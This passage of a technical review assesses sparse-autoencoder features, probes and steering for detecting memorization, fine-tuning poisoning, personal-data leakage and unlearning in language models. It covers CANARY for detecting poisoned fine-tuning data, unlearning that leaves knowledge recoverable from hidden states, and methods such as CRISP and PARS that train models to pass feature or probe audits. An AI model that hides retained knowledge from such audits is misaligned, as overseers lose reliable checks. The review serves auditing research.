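A low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee reproducible features either. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on different amounts of data with reference SAEs trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B came fairly close to the reference's reconstruction quality, but only 2% of the features matched. With 50 million tokens, 29% matched.

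### Sparse probes against plain probes

Even unstable features could be useful if classifiers built on them were more accurate. With few or noisy labels, a plain probe may rely on irrelevant details. Features that correspond to meaningful concepts might help a classifier avoid that.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this idea on 113 classification tasks, such as recognizing front-page headlines or ungrammatical sentences. For each task, they selected up to 128 features whose average activations differed most between the two classes, then trained a logistic regression on them. They compared this with methods that used the whole hidden state, including logistic regression and small neural networks.

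The researchers picked the best method for each task on validation data and measured its AUROC on separate test data, so the test results could not influence the choice. Adding SAE probes to the available methods slightly lowered the average AUROC. It also did not raise the average when the researchers used fewer training examples or made one class much rarer. When some labels were wrong, the SAE probe did no better than plain logistic regression in a direct comparison.

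SAE probes often did worse than plain probes when the test texts differed from the training texts. One feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English texts but only 0.64 in their French translations. A similar failure would matter to auditors, who often have to train a probe on one kind of text and apply it to another.

The study also shows how a weak baseline can make SAEs look better than they are. SAE probes that combined features from all tokens beat plain probes on 19.6% of tasks when the plain probes used only the last token. When the plain probes could also combine information from all tokens, the figure fell to 8.7%. When both types used only the last token, it was 2.2%.

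SAE features did help the researchers notice problems in their datasets. In a task of classifying texts as written by a person or by ChatGPT, one of the most useful features responded mainly to periods. It was useful because the AI-written texts more often ended in a period, while the human ones more often ended in a space. Membership benchmarks can contain similar shortcuts, and readable features could help find them. But the researchers also found the punctuation difference by looking at which tokens a plain logistic regression scored highest.

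These tasks test whether a probe can recognize a text's content, style or source, so the results don't directly show how well SAE probes would do at membership inference, but they do remove the main reason to expect an advantage. For fine-tuned models, an SAE probe would also have to beat strong tests based on model outputs. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) presents an attack that compares the fine-tuned model with the original, focusing on tokens the model gets wrong. At a false positive rate of 1%, it detected 46.7% of members for a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B. For GPT-2, it detected 82.6% after ordinary fine-tuning but only 1.5% after LoRA. An internal test therefore has the most room to improve on output tests when a model was fine-tuned with LoRA.

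### Detecting a kind of training data

The best evidence in favor of sparse features comes from Parekh (2026), in *CANARY*, which has nothing to do with the canary strings that text owners use. CANARY tries to detect whether someone mixed harmful examples into a model's fine-tuning data. It needs the original model, the fine-tuned model and 10 to 30 prompts on the relevant subject, but no labeled examples of harmful text:

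1. It runs each prompt through both models and subtracts the original model's hidden state from the fine-tuned model's.
2. It passes the difference through an SAE trained on the original model.
3. It sets features that mostly reflect style and formatting to zero and reconstructs the difference from the rest.
4. It takes the squared length of the result as the score and averages it over the prompts.

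Parekh fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on medical advice, some of which was harmful. CANARY separated contaminated models from clean ones with an AUROC of 1.000 even when only 1% of the examples were harmful. The AUROC was about 0.5 for fine-tuning on harmless legal text or random tokens, so the score doesn't respond to just any change in the model. Detection was weaker for SmolLM2-1.7B (about 0.82) and for Qwen models fine-tuned with a small LoRA adapter (0.82 to 0.86).

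Parekh also compared CANARY with other methods, but on a different task, which was to pick out harmful prompts from a mixed set:

| Score | AUROC | Needs labeled examples |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the change in the hidden state | 0.88 | No |
| Largest components of the change, without an SAE | 0.88 | No |
| CANARY | 0.96 | No |
| Difference between the two models' output probabilities | 0.96 | No |
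| Linear probe | 1.00 | Yes |

The SAE raises the AUROC from 0.88 to 0.96 among methods that use hidden states without labels, but a simple comparison of output probabilities does equally well. Parekh's claim that CANARY detects contamination long before any output test relies on comparing it with a different method, which generates text and checks it for harmful content. That method found nothing until 7.5% of the examples were harmful. To show that hidden states have an advantage, he would need to run the comparison of output probabilities on the contaminated models too.

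The perfect detection at 1% contamination also needs an explanation. The gap between contaminated and clean models was 3.28 standard deviations with 1% harmful examples and 3.67 with 20%. If the score measured the influence of harmful data, the gap should grow much more. Parekh's formula for the smallest detectable share of harmful examples assumes that the gap grows in proportion to that share. With his published values for Qwen, the formula gives a limit of about 5.5% for an AUROC of 0.95, but he reports about 0.3%. The result may still be correct, but other researchers should repeat it before anyone relies on it.

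Even if CANARY holds up, it detects that a model trained on a certain kind of data, which is quite different from membership inference. Many examples of the same kind can reinforce each other. Suppose 100 harmful examples each move a hidden state by one unit in a shared direction and one unit in a direction specific to that example. The shared movements add up to 100 units. The specific movements are nearly perpendicular to each other, so they add up to only about 10 units, and any single document contributes just one.

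A membership test has to detect whether a particular document was in the training data. If a developer replaced one of the 100 examples with another piece of harmful advice, CANARY's score should hardly change, even though the original example would no longer be a member.

This difference can explain why the SAE helps CANARY but hurts membership inference. Passing a change through an SAE keeps the parts that match common features and discards much of the rest. For CANARY, the discarded part is mostly noise that would hide a broad shift toward harmful advice. For membership inference, it can include the trace of the document. A company could therefore use a method like CANARY to screen a fine-tuned model from a supplier, but it couldn't use the score to tell an author whether the supplier had trained on her book.

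## What switching features off shows

A classifier can detect a sign of memorization that the model doesn't use. When Rupa and Andy removed their probe's direction from Pythia-70M's hidden states, the model recalled memorized texts almost as well as before. To find out whether a model uses a feature, researchers have to change the feature and see how the output changes. They can ablate it (set its activation to zero), clamp it to another fixed value, or steer the model by adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the hidden state.

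If switching off a feature stops recall, the feature may have carried the memorized content. It may instead have carried something more general that the model needs before it can recite, such as a signal that an email address comes next. Or the change may have been so large that a change of that size in any direction would have disrupted the model. Distinguishing these explanations requires experiments with good controls.

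### Leaked email addresses

Frikha, Ar Razi and colleagues (2025), in *PrivacyScalpel*, tried to stop models from leaking email addresses by editing the models' features. They fine-tuned Gemma2-2b and Llama2-7b on the Enron emails, a public archive of real company correspondence, then gave each model about 13,200 prompts, such as "The email address of Karen Arnold is". Gemma2-2b gave the correct address for 5.15% of them.

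Their method has four steps:

1. They train a linear probe at each layer to separate texts that contain an email address from texts that don't, and choose the most accurate layer. For Gemma2-2b this was layer 9, at 94.7%.
2. They train an SAE with 65,536 features on that layer.
3. They run Enron texts through the SAE and rank the features by how strongly they activate on email addresses.
4. As the model generates each token, they either set the top-ranked features to zero or steer the hidden state away from a direction associated with email addresses.

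They also made the same kinds of changes directly to the hidden state, without an SAE. Accuracy here is the average over three question-answering benchmarks.

| Change to Gemma2-2b | Leakage, with SAE | Accuracy, with SAE | Leakage, without SAE | Accuracy, without SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.15% | 58.52% | 5.15% | 58.77% |
| Set the top 1,000 to zero | 0.03% | 58.25% | 2.83% | 58.07% |
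| Set the top 2,000 to zero | 0.01% | 58.05% | 0.01% | 55.40% |
| Steer with a probe on the top-ranked entries | 0.00% | 58.19% | 0.03% | 58.07% |
| Steer with the difference between averages | 0.00% | 56.60% | 0.00% | 57.25% |

In the best SAE result, no leaks remain and the model keeps 99.4% of its original accuracy. Frikha and colleagues conclude that editing sparse features works better than editing the raw hidden state. The table supports this for zeroing, but much less for steering. Steering without an SAE left about four leaks in 13,200 prompts and kept 98.8% of the accuracy. In the last row, the version without an SAE is more accurate than the version with one.

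The accuracy figures are also a poor measure of side effects. Setting 2,000 of the 2,304 numbers in Gemma2-2b's hidden state to zero lowered accuracy by less than four points, perhaps because the change affects only the latest token. Since the benchmark barely detects a change this large, it can't show that a smaller one was harmless.

The method also doesn't distinguish memorized email addresses from others. It selects features that respond to email addresses in general, including ones a user has just typed. Frikha and colleagues didn't test whether the edited model could still copy an address from its prompt. If it couldn't, the method would have blocked email addresses in general and left the memorized ones in the weights.

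In one check, they replaced the hidden states at a given layer with the SAE's reconstructions, without changing any features. Leakage stayed at 5.15% at layer 9 but fell to 3.27% at layer 20, so the SAE's reconstruction error at layer 20 must have included something the model needed to recall some of the addresses.

### Random directions as a control

A large change to a hidden state in any direction can make the correct answer less probable, because most changes make a precise string harder to produce. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this could explain apparent successes in suppressing personal data.

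They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B on invented medical notes, each ending with a name, patient ID, phone number and email address. They trained SAEs at three layers of each model, which gave 36 combinations of model, layer and type of data. For each combination, they chose the feature whose suppression most reduced the log-probability of the correct data. They then changed each hidden state h as follows:

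h′ = h − 2zw

Here z is the feature's activation and w is its direction. Subtracting the feature's contribution twice reverses it, whereas subtracting it once would only remove it. The control makes a change of the same size at the same tokens, but in a random direction.

In 17 of the 36 cases, the chosen feature lowered the average log-probability of the correct data by at least 0.3, which would normally count as success. Lee and colleagues also required the correct tokens to fall in the model's ranking of possible next tokens, and the feature to have at least five times the control's effect on both measures. Only one case met all these requirements, and lowering the last one from five times to two raised the number to three.

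A random direction may be an unfair comparison because it can push hidden states into regions the model does not normally reach. The researchers therefore repeated the test in four cases with the directions of 20 other features from the same SAE. The table gives the changes in the log-probability of patients' names.

| Model and layer | Chosen feature | Random direction | Other features with a stronger effect |
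|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 16 | −1.06 | −0.001 | 0 of 20 |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 18 | −1.38 | −0.88 | 2 of 20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 8 | −4.57 | −1.97 | 14 of 20 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | −2.80 | −7.52 | 20 of 20 |

The largest drops are the least specific. In the Gemma case, switching off any other feature suppressed the names more than switching off the chosen one. Switching off the chosen feature also cut the model's score on a medical exam from 60.5% to 34.5%. In the Qwen case, the score on the same exam fell from 57.0% to 23.5%, about the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions.

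The first row is the case that passed. Switching the feature off had a specific effect and didn't lower accuracy on three benchmarks. But a drop of 1.06 nats in log-probability leaves each token about a third as probable as before, so an attacker who can sample many times might still get the name.

These results don't directly refute *PrivacyScalpel*, because Lee and colleagues used different models and changed one feature at a time, while Frikha and colleagues changed up to 5,000 and measured actual leaks. But Frikha and colleagues didn't use random directions as a control, so they can't rule out that their changes disrupted the model's ability to write email addresses in general.

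None of the names, IDs, phone numbers or email addresses in the critique's tests were in the fine-tuning data, so the tests measure how well a model predicts personal data in a familiar format. They can't show which features the model uses to recall a record from training.

This also affects the paper's second experiment, which selects features by how often they activate just before the personal data. The researchers set each feature to zero and measured how strongly the model still preferred the original data to a replacement. For 146 of 150 features, they count the result as indistinguishable from a random change. However, a feature counts as distinguishable only if the remaining preference is less than half or more than twice what remains after the random change, so a feature responsible for a third of the preference would usually be missed. The models clearly preferred the original email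 addresses, which Lee and colleagues interpret as memorization. But they had built each address from the patient's name, so a model may have learned the pattern instead.

### Steering against verbatim recall

Suri, Anand and Bhaskar (2025), in *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering*, tested steering on text that a model had probably memorized. They asked Gemma-2-9B-IT for the opening lines of 40 famous novels and measured how much of each true opening it reproduced in the right order. In each of 100 runs, they steered with a random feature from an SAE at layer 9, 20 or 31, at a random strength between −100 and 100.

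Recall dropped markedly once the steering strength exceeded 50 in either direction. The researchers found no single feature responsible and concluded that any sufficiently strong disturbance reduces recall. They present this as evidence that steering works, but it also supports Lee and colleagues' objection. If steering a random feature can stop a model from reciting *Pride and Prejudice*, stopping it with a carefully chosen feature doesn't show that the choice mattered.

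Steering also made the model write worse, especially at earlier layers. The researchers had it paraphrase 50 news sentences and scored the paraphrases with BERTScore and METEOR, which measure similarity to a reference text. They also measured perplexity, which is higher for less natural text.

| Steered layer | BERTScore | METEOR | Perplexity relative to the unsteered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.42 | 33.61 | 1.00 |
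| 9 | 42.18 | 13.94 | 2.17 |
| 20 | 46.04 | 17.63 | 1.80 |
| 31 | 50.29 | 21.93 | 1.79 |

These averages include runs with weak steering, so the loss of fluency is probably greater at strengths that suppress recall. On reasoning tests, strengths below 25 had little effect at any layer. Above 50, steering at layers 9 and 20 clearly hurt performance on questions about dates, logic and sarcasm, but steering at layer 31 did not. Suri and colleagues therefore recommend late layers and strengths between 50 and 100.

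Some of the steered answers show that the model hadn't lost the content. In one run, the model was asked for the opening of the first Harry Potter book while a feature for rhyming words was suppressed. It no longer gave the exact sentence, but it still wrote about a very proud Mr. Dursley from number four Privet Drive. A test for verbatim text would count this as successful suppression, even though the answer obviously draws on the book.

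### From zeroing features to changing the weights

Other researchers have used features to make models unlearn a body of knowledge rather than verbatim text. Farrell, Lau and Conmy made an early attempt in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models* (2024). They used multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology from the WMDP benchmark, and kept only those that a model answered correctly in all 24 orderings of the four options.

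One feature in Gemma-2b-it responds to text about natural selection and adaptation. Setting it to zero had no effect on one question about antibiotic resistance in bats, and the model still gave the correct answer a probability above 0.99. Clamping the feature to about −20 made the model give a wrong answer with the same confidence.

Zeroing a feature removes its contribution, while clamping it to a large negative value pushes the model's activations in the opposite direction. ReLU never outputs negative values, so the SAE's features could not normally combine to produce the clamped state. If zeroing leaves the answer unchanged and only negative clamping alters it, that is weak evidence that the feature stored the answer. A reference model would also not be expected to put more than 99% probability on one wrong option.

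Clamping 10 to 50 features at once lowered Gemma-2-2b-it's scores on the hazardous questions about as much as RMU did. It reduced accuracy on unrelated questions more than RMU, but raised the loss on ordinary web text less. Farrell and colleagues also tried replacing the chosen directions with random ones, which worked much worse in Gemma-2-2b-it but just as well in the older Gemma-2b-it. The researchers acknowledge that the original knowledge remains in the weights, since their method changes only activations.

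*SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, Dynamic SAE Guardrails, that reduced the side effects by clamping features only when a whole text seems to be about the forbidden subject. The method picks features that activate much more strongly on the forget set than on the retain set. For each new text, it calculates the share of tokens on which at least one of these features is active. It clamps the features only if that share is higher than in about 95% of retain-set texts.

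The guardrail reduced accuracy to 29.6% on hazardous biology questions that Gemma-2-2b-it had originally answered correctly, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Accuracy on the same questions was 50.0% with RMU and 59.2% with Farrell and colleagues' method. Accuracy on unrelated questions stayed above 99%, but those questions covered history, computer science, geography and human aging, so the score would barely change if the model had stopped answering ordinary biology questions. That is a real possibility, because the guardrail also beat RMU when the researchers chose features just by searching their descriptions for "Biology".

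The guardrail was much less effective against verbatim recall. The researchers fine-tuned models on news articles and books from the MUSE benchmark, then compared scores before and after unlearning:

| Score on the forget set | News, before | News, after | Books, before | Books, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about the content | 29.51 | 0.44 | 33.90 | 1.79 |
| Reproducing the text | 21.15 | 11.80 | 15.80 | 8.73 |

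The models could answer almost no questions about the material but kept more than half of their original score for reproducing it. An auditor who only asked questions would have concluded that nearly all of it was gone. Muhamed and colleagues warn that traces may remain. Anyone who has the weights can also run the model without the guardrail.

*CRISP*, by Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2025), addresses that last problem by training the change into the weights. It selects features that are more active on the target text than on harmless text from the same field. It then fine-tunes the model with LoRA to lower those features' activations on the target text while keeping hidden states on the harmless text close to the original. *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* (2025) also uses features to guide changes to the weights.

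For Llama-3.1-8B, CRISP cut accuracy on the hazardous biology questions from 68.3% to 30.9%, and RMU cut it to 34.5%. Accuracy on ordinary biology fell from 76.8% to 74.1% with CRISP and to 67.8% with RMU. For Gemma-2-2B, RMU lowered accuracy on the hazardous questions slightly more, but CRISP again preserved more ordinary biology. This is a better test of side effects than the one for the guardrail because it measures accuracy on a neighboring subject. Ashuach and colleagues caution that information may persist elsewhere in the hidden states and that they don't know how well CRISP resists determined attempts to extract it.

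CRISP also makes unlearning harder to verify with sparse features, because it trains the model to keep certain features inactive. An auditor who checks those features will find them inactive whether or not the content is gone. Suppose a feature activates when the hidden state's component in some direction exceeds 0.5. If training shrinks that component from 3 to 0.4, the feature's activation becomes zero, but later layers can still use the remaining 0.4. The auditor would need a test that the developer hadn't trained the model to pass.

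### A model that understands French but doesn't write it

*Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow*, listed for ICML 2026, ablates a single French-specific feature in Gemma 3 to test whether ablation removes a capability. The model stopped producing French, but its comprehension of French remained, and it did as well as before on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. The paper concludes that such interventions change what a model tends to generate without changing its knowledge.

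Earlier work fits this interpretation. In *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering* (2025), changing one feature at one layer of a Gemma model switched its output language with up to 90% success. Such a feature could select the output language without containing any French vocabulary or grammar.

*Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) interprets a similar result differently. Ablating a language's features raised the loss mainly on text in that language, which the researchers describe as losing specific language capabilities. But a model that understands French perfectly and avoids writing it would also have a high loss on French text, so a higher loss can't distinguish the two interpretations.

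French is a general skill that a model learns from an enormous amount of text, and a memorized phone number might behave differently. Researchers could run the same kind of test on memorized text. If ablating a feature stops a model from reciting a passage, they could check whether it can still pick the true version from several altered ones. If it can, the ablation blocked the recitation but left the content in place.

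A well-controlled ablation can therefore show that a model needs a feature to produce an output from the tested prompts. It doesn't show that the feature stores the content, because the model may need the feature only to start reciting or to choose a format. The content may also be stored elsewhere. Other prompts may reach it by a different route, and, as *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) points out, changing features can't affect whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. An ablation that doesn't stop the output is just as ambiguous, since a model with two copies of a phone number can lose access to either one and still produce the number. Researchers can also put features back into an unlearned model, as in *Suppression or Deletion* (2026).

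### Where verbatim recall sits

*Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (Lasy, Knees and Woltran, 2025) uses circuits rather than an SAE to look for the parts of a model responsible for recall. A circuit is a small set of connections, or edges, between a model's components that can perform a task largely on its own.

In one study, researchers collected 4,047 Wikipedia passages for which GPT-Neo-125M, a small open model, correctly continues the first 50 tokens with the next 50. They shortened each opening until the model stopped following the memorized text, to find the point where it either starts reciting or diverges. They then replaced the information flowing along different edges in the model with information from a similar text that leads to a different continuation. They found separate circuits for starting and continuing a memorized passage. Each used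 at most 5% of the model's edges and preserved at least 85% of its performance on the task.

Circuits that can start recall can also continue it, but some circuits can only continue it. Circuits that block recall of Wikipedia text also block recall of computer code, emails and web pages. Circuits that induce recall transfer less well to other kinds of text. If the same few connections can block recall of very different texts, they are probably a route that many memorized texts share, rather than where those texts are stored. The French feature is likewise a route to writing French.

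The search can also miss anything the two contrasting texts share. If both versions of a biography depend on the same stored information, swapping one for the other leaves that information in place, and the edges carrying it won't appear in the circuit. Most of the examples Lasy and colleagues give are also short, formulaic biographies, such as one of a Polish weightlifter, and a model could guess parts of these without having memorized them.

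*Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yang and Potts, 2024) addressed the guessing problem by controlling the training data. The researchers took partly trained Pythia models and continued training two copies of each on the same data, except that they added a set of new passages to one copy's data at regular intervals. The other copy shows roughly what the model would have done without those passages.

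To find out which tokens depend on the opening that triggers recall, researchers replaced the hidden state of one token in the opening, at one layer, with a hidden state from random text. If the model's next word changed, the original word depended on the replaced state. Only some of the memorized words depended on the opening in this way. For example, the first Harry Potter book opens with the Dursleys being "perfectly normal, thank you very much". The model needs the earlier text to produce "thank", but once it has written "thank", ordinary knowledge of English is enough to produce "you". The share of words that depend on the opening falls as the model recites more of the text.

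The states that trigger recall are spread over several tokens and encode fairly abstract information about the text. Recall also seems to rely on general language ability. Larger models and those further into training memorized longer stretches, and models usually memorized normal passages better than the same passages with their tokens shuffled. If memorization mainly worked by attaching a text to a unique identifier, the shuffled versions should have been easy to store too.

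These findings are compatible with Lasy and colleagues' small circuits. A few connections may determine whether the model starts reciting, while the words themselves come from information spread across the model and from its general ability to predict text. A developer trying to make a model unlearn a passage can therefore block those connections and stop the recitation without removing much of what produces it. Huang and colleagues varied the prompts and found that unlearning methods often failed to remove memorized passages and also made the models worse at ordinary text.

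## What unlearned models still hold in their hidden states

Auditors can also read an unlearned model's hidden states without changing the model. But an inactive feature or a probe accuracy of 90% means little unless they know what they would find in a model that never trained on the forget set. Retraining a large language model without that data is usually too expensive, so the most informative comparisons come from image classifiers and one very small language model.

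### Features for known and unknown names

Some SAE features respond to whether a model recognizes a name, whoever the name belongs to. Yamashita, Ito and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models*, used these features to check what unlearning changes inside a model. They ran two sets of names through the original model, one of real people and one of invented people it can't know, and recorded which features were active on the last token of each name. Each feature gets a score:

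score = (share of known names that activate it) − (share of unknown names that activate it)

A feature that activates on 80% of the known names and 10% of the unknown ones scores 0.7, which makes it a known-entity feature. A feature with a strongly negative score is an unknown-entity feature.

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to unlearn famous people, stopping when the model answered none of the test questions about the person correctly or after 200 passes. They then gave it the person's name and measured how often the five strongest known-entity features and the five strongest unknown-entity features activated at each layer, averaged over 20 people. Gradient ascent partly suppressed the known-entity features but did not make the unknown-entity features more active. The model had largely stopped giving correct answers about these people, but it still didn't process their names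 as it processes the names of people it doesn't know.

A second measurement doesn't need an SAE. As with the logit lens, the researchers converted the hidden state at the end of the name into the 50 most probable tokens. They then calculated the "attribute rate", the percentage of those tokens that appear in passages about that person. Gradient ascent left this rate almost unchanged. This is better evidence of suppression than the features are, because the rate reflects what the model associates with the person, not just whether it recognizes the name. It also avoids the risk that an SAE trained on the original model gives misleading results on the unlearned one. That risk matters here because gradient ascent often reduces a model's answers to nonsense by the time they contain no correct facts.

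Yamashita and colleagues also propose their own unlearning method, which trains the model to weaken the known-entity features and strengthen the unknown-entity features. To compare methods fairly, they stopped each one before accuracy on other knowledge fell by more than 10%. The table gives the best version of each method, averaged over 100 people.

| Method | Correct answers about forgotten people, Llama-3.1-8B | Correct answers about forgotten people, Gemma-2-9B |
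|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 81.1% | 80.1% |
| NPO | 69.3% | 73.9% |
| Gradient ascent | 65.5% | 71.6% |
| RMU | 56.9% | 73.9% |
| Training on the features | 46.8% | 57.1% |

Their method does best, but the Llama model still answers almost half of the questions. It also passed the feature test, as known-entity features fell and unknown-entity features rose. As with CRISP, passing proves little because the method trains exactly those features. The attribute rate also fell, mostly in the middle and later layers, which is more independent evidence. Both results come from models trained until they answered as few questions as possible, so they don't show what an auditor would find in the more usable models from the table.

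These features are of little use for detecting verbatim memorization, because a model can recognize a novelist's name without having memorized a page of the novels. It can also memorize a page by someone whose name it doesn't recognize.

### One dictionary for two models

An SAE trained on the original model may lack directions that the unlearned model uses. MNEME, the tool in *REVIVING YOUR MNEME* (Kassem, Shi and colleagues, 2025), avoids this by using a crosscoder, a variant of the SAE trained on both models. The crosscoder's encoder takes both models' hidden states for the same text and produces a single list of features. Each feature has two directions, one for reconstructing each model's hidden state. If a feature's direction is much shorter for the unlearned model than for the original, unlearning has weakened that feature.

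The researchers trained the crosscoder on about 200 million tokens of general text, at layer 14 of each model. Another language model then described the features that had changed and assigned them to subjects such as chemistry or law. Neither step requires the forget set, which would help an auditor who isn't allowed to see it.

MNEME was tested on three models that had unlearned hazardous biology through RMU, to see whether it could predict which subjects in MMLU, a broad knowledge test, the models had become worse at. It found 96% of the affected subjects for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and 92% for an 8-billion-parameter one. For Zephyr-7B, the paper's text gives 98% but its chart shows 88%. Random guessing found 47%. These scores ignore false alarms, so a tool that flagged every subject would get 100%.

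MNEME therefore detects side effects but does not test removal, because the researchers never checked whether the hazardous knowledge was still in the hidden states. They observed that the features' directions in the crosscoder got shorter as models forgot more, and suggest that unlearning progressively suppresses or removes features. But a shorter direction could mean either suppression or removal. The crosscoder explained over 95% of the variance in the hidden states, and the hazardous knowledge could survive in the unexplained part. In an earlier workshop version, Kassem, Farnadi and colleagues report that retraining on texts that strongly activate the features partly reversed the side effects.

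Like an SAE, a crosscoder is unlikely to have a feature for a rare string. Kassem and colleagues acknowledge that general text may not reveal even rare capabilities unless the training data contains extra examples of them.

### Image classifiers that seem to forget

Image classifiers are small enough to retrain without the forgotten data, so researchers can compare an unlearned model with one that never saw that data. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) made classifiers forget a whole class of images, such as airplanes. They then froze each network and trained a linear probe on its last hidden layer, using labeled images of every class, including the forgotten one. The table shows accuracy on images of the forgotten class for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, standard image datasets with 10 and 100 classes.

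| Model | CIFAR-10, output | CIFAR-10, probe | CIFAR-100, output | CIFAR-100, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 94.0% | 74.4% | 75.0% |
| SalUn | 0.0% | 92.6% | 0.0% | 77.8% |
| UNSIR | 0.5% | 85.3% | 3.8% | 73.6% |
| SCRUB | 0.0% | 74.8% | 0.2% | 72.4% |
| NegGrad+ | 0.0% | 67.1% | 0.0% | 67.2% |
| Retrained without the class | 0.0% | 77.4% | 0.0% | 85.2% |

The middle rows show four published unlearning methods for classifiers. The outputs of all four models suggest that they have forgotten the class almost completely, but the probe still detects it most of the time.

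The last row shows that a probe can recognize airplanes with 77.4% accuracy even in a network that never saw one during training. The network learned about shapes and backgrounds from other classes, and the probe uses its own labeled images to learn how these differ for airplanes. High probe accuracy is therefore not evidence that a model kept information about a class. On CIFAR-10, SalUn and UNSIR exceed the retrained network by 15 and 8 points, which suggests that they kept information about the class. SCRUB and NegGrad+ fall below it. On CIFAR-100, all four methods fall below the retrained network, as does the original network, even though it trained on the class.

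Gao and colleagues recognize this, but look for methods that push probe accuracy below the retrained network's. One of their methods reaches 31.2% on CIFAR-10. That goes too far if the aim is for the model to behave as though it had never trained on the data, and the unusually low probe accuracy might reveal which class someone had deleted.

Another experiment in the same paper shows more directly that output tests can't establish removal. The researchers applied the unlearning methods only to the final classification layer, so the hidden states stayed exactly the same and no information was removed from them. In most cases, accuracy on the forgotten class still fell to nearly zero, while accuracy on the other classes stayed about as high as when they updated the whole network.

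They also explain how this happens. The final layer has a weight vector w for each class and gives an image with hidden state h the score w · h. In a well-trained classifier, the hidden states for airplanes cluster around an average μ, and the airplane vector w points the same way. Gao and colleagues prove that, in an idealized network with fixed hidden states, a form of gradient ascent changes that vector to

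w = −(1 − γ) μ, with γ between 0 and 1

The final layer's airplane vector now points directly away from the hidden states of airplane images, so the network never predicts that class. Those hidden states still form a separate cluster that a new final layer could identify.

Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, compared the hidden states of unlearned networks with those of retrained networks more directly. They trained ten networks without the forgotten class, from different random starting weights, because even two retrained networks never match exactly. They measured how similarly two networks arrange the same images using centered kernel alignment (CKA), which is 1 when the arrangements are the same. For images of the forgotten class in CIFAR-10, another retrained network had an average CKA of 0.800 with these ten. The original network scored 0.580 before unlearning and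 0.517 after unlearning with SCRUB. SCRUB reduced output accuracy on these images to zero but moved the network's hidden states slightly further from those of the retrained networks.

A low CKA doesn't always mean that the network still holds the forgotten class. The Amnesiac method scored 0.087, far below the original network's score. The hidden states it produced don't resemble those of a retrained network, but the method may have scrambled them rather than preserved the class. If a network falls outside the range of the ten retrained ones, Yong and colleagues report a detectable mismatch. If it falls inside, they report only that they found none, and they say this doesn't certify complete forgetting.

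### A new output layer at every depth

For language models, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, prove that a similar separation between outputs and hidden states is possible. A language model's output layer turns the last hidden state h into one score per token:

scores = W h + b

The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities, which depend only on the differences between scores. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and so do scores of 7, 6 and 5. If moving h along some direction v raises every token's score by the same amount, the model could store an answer as a position along v without affecting its output probabilities.

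Their theorem also covers directions that affect the scores slightly unevenly. Let ε measure that unevenness, μ the average position along v for each possible answer, and τ² the variance of random noise along v. Under assumptions about the noise, the information about the answer is bounded by

in the output: at most ε² Var(μ)

in the hidden state: at least ½ log(1 + N(μ)/τ²)

The entropy power N(μ) measures how widely the answers are spread along v. With ε = 0, the output contains no information about the answer, but the second bound doesn't change because it doesn't contain ε. This proves that a model can retain an answer even when its outputs contain no information about it. Whether real unlearning methods produce such models is an empirical question.

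To find out what an unlearned model still holds in its hidden states, researchers gave each layer its own copy of the output layer. They froze the rest of the model, trained each copy to produce the answers to some of the forget-set questions from that layer's hidden states, and then tested it on the remaining questions. Each copy acts as a probe that has to write the answer rather than choose between a few options.

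For one question about a news article, the model had to give the year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish, which was 2005. After unlearning with NPO, the model answered 2004, but the trained copy at layer 28 produced 2005. The copy at that layer also produced 2005 for models unlearned with two other methods, which had answered 2000 and 2001. Reisizadeh and colleagues report substantial recovery of this kind on TOFU, MUSE and WMDP. They found severe leakage even for RMU, which had looked robust when researchers tested it with linear classifiers on multiple-choice questions.

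This is a stronger test than the logit lens, because the new output layer can adapt to the format of an earlier layer. But its successes are harder to interpret, because the copy trains on other answers from the same forget set. It may learn which years or names are likely, and a single correct year could be a lucky guess. The retrained image classifiers show how much a probe can achieve without any stored information about the forgotten data. Here, too, the useful measure is how much more the probe recovers from the unlearned model than from a reference model.

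Reisizadeh and colleagues also train models to defeat these probes, with a method called PARS. After this training, the layer-28 copy produced "2 Silicon Valley techies" for the stag-party question. They count this as genuine erasure, but a reference model's hidden states would probably yield a plausible wrong year. The nonsense may mean that training disrupted the hidden states instead of returning them to what they would have been without the article.

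### Memorized licenses after unlearning

Rupa and Andy applied unlearning methods to the software licenses and other texts that Pythia-70M had memorized, then repeated their test of whether a probe can recognize a memorized text it wasn't trained on. The methods included IDK, which trains a model to answer that it doesn't know, and their own method, probe-geometry alignment (PGA). PGA trains the model until the probe's direction no longer separates memorized texts from their paraphrases.

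| Method | Drop in log-probability of memorized text (nats per token) | Capability kept | Probe accuracy at the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 100% | 0.929 |
| Gradient ascent | 62.22 | 1.9% | 0.929 |
| NPO | 18.99 | 38.9% | 0.929 |
| RMU | 0.02 | 67.0% | 0.857 |
| IDK | 1.05 | 79.4% | 0.929 |
| PGA | 3.25 | 88.6% | 1.000 |

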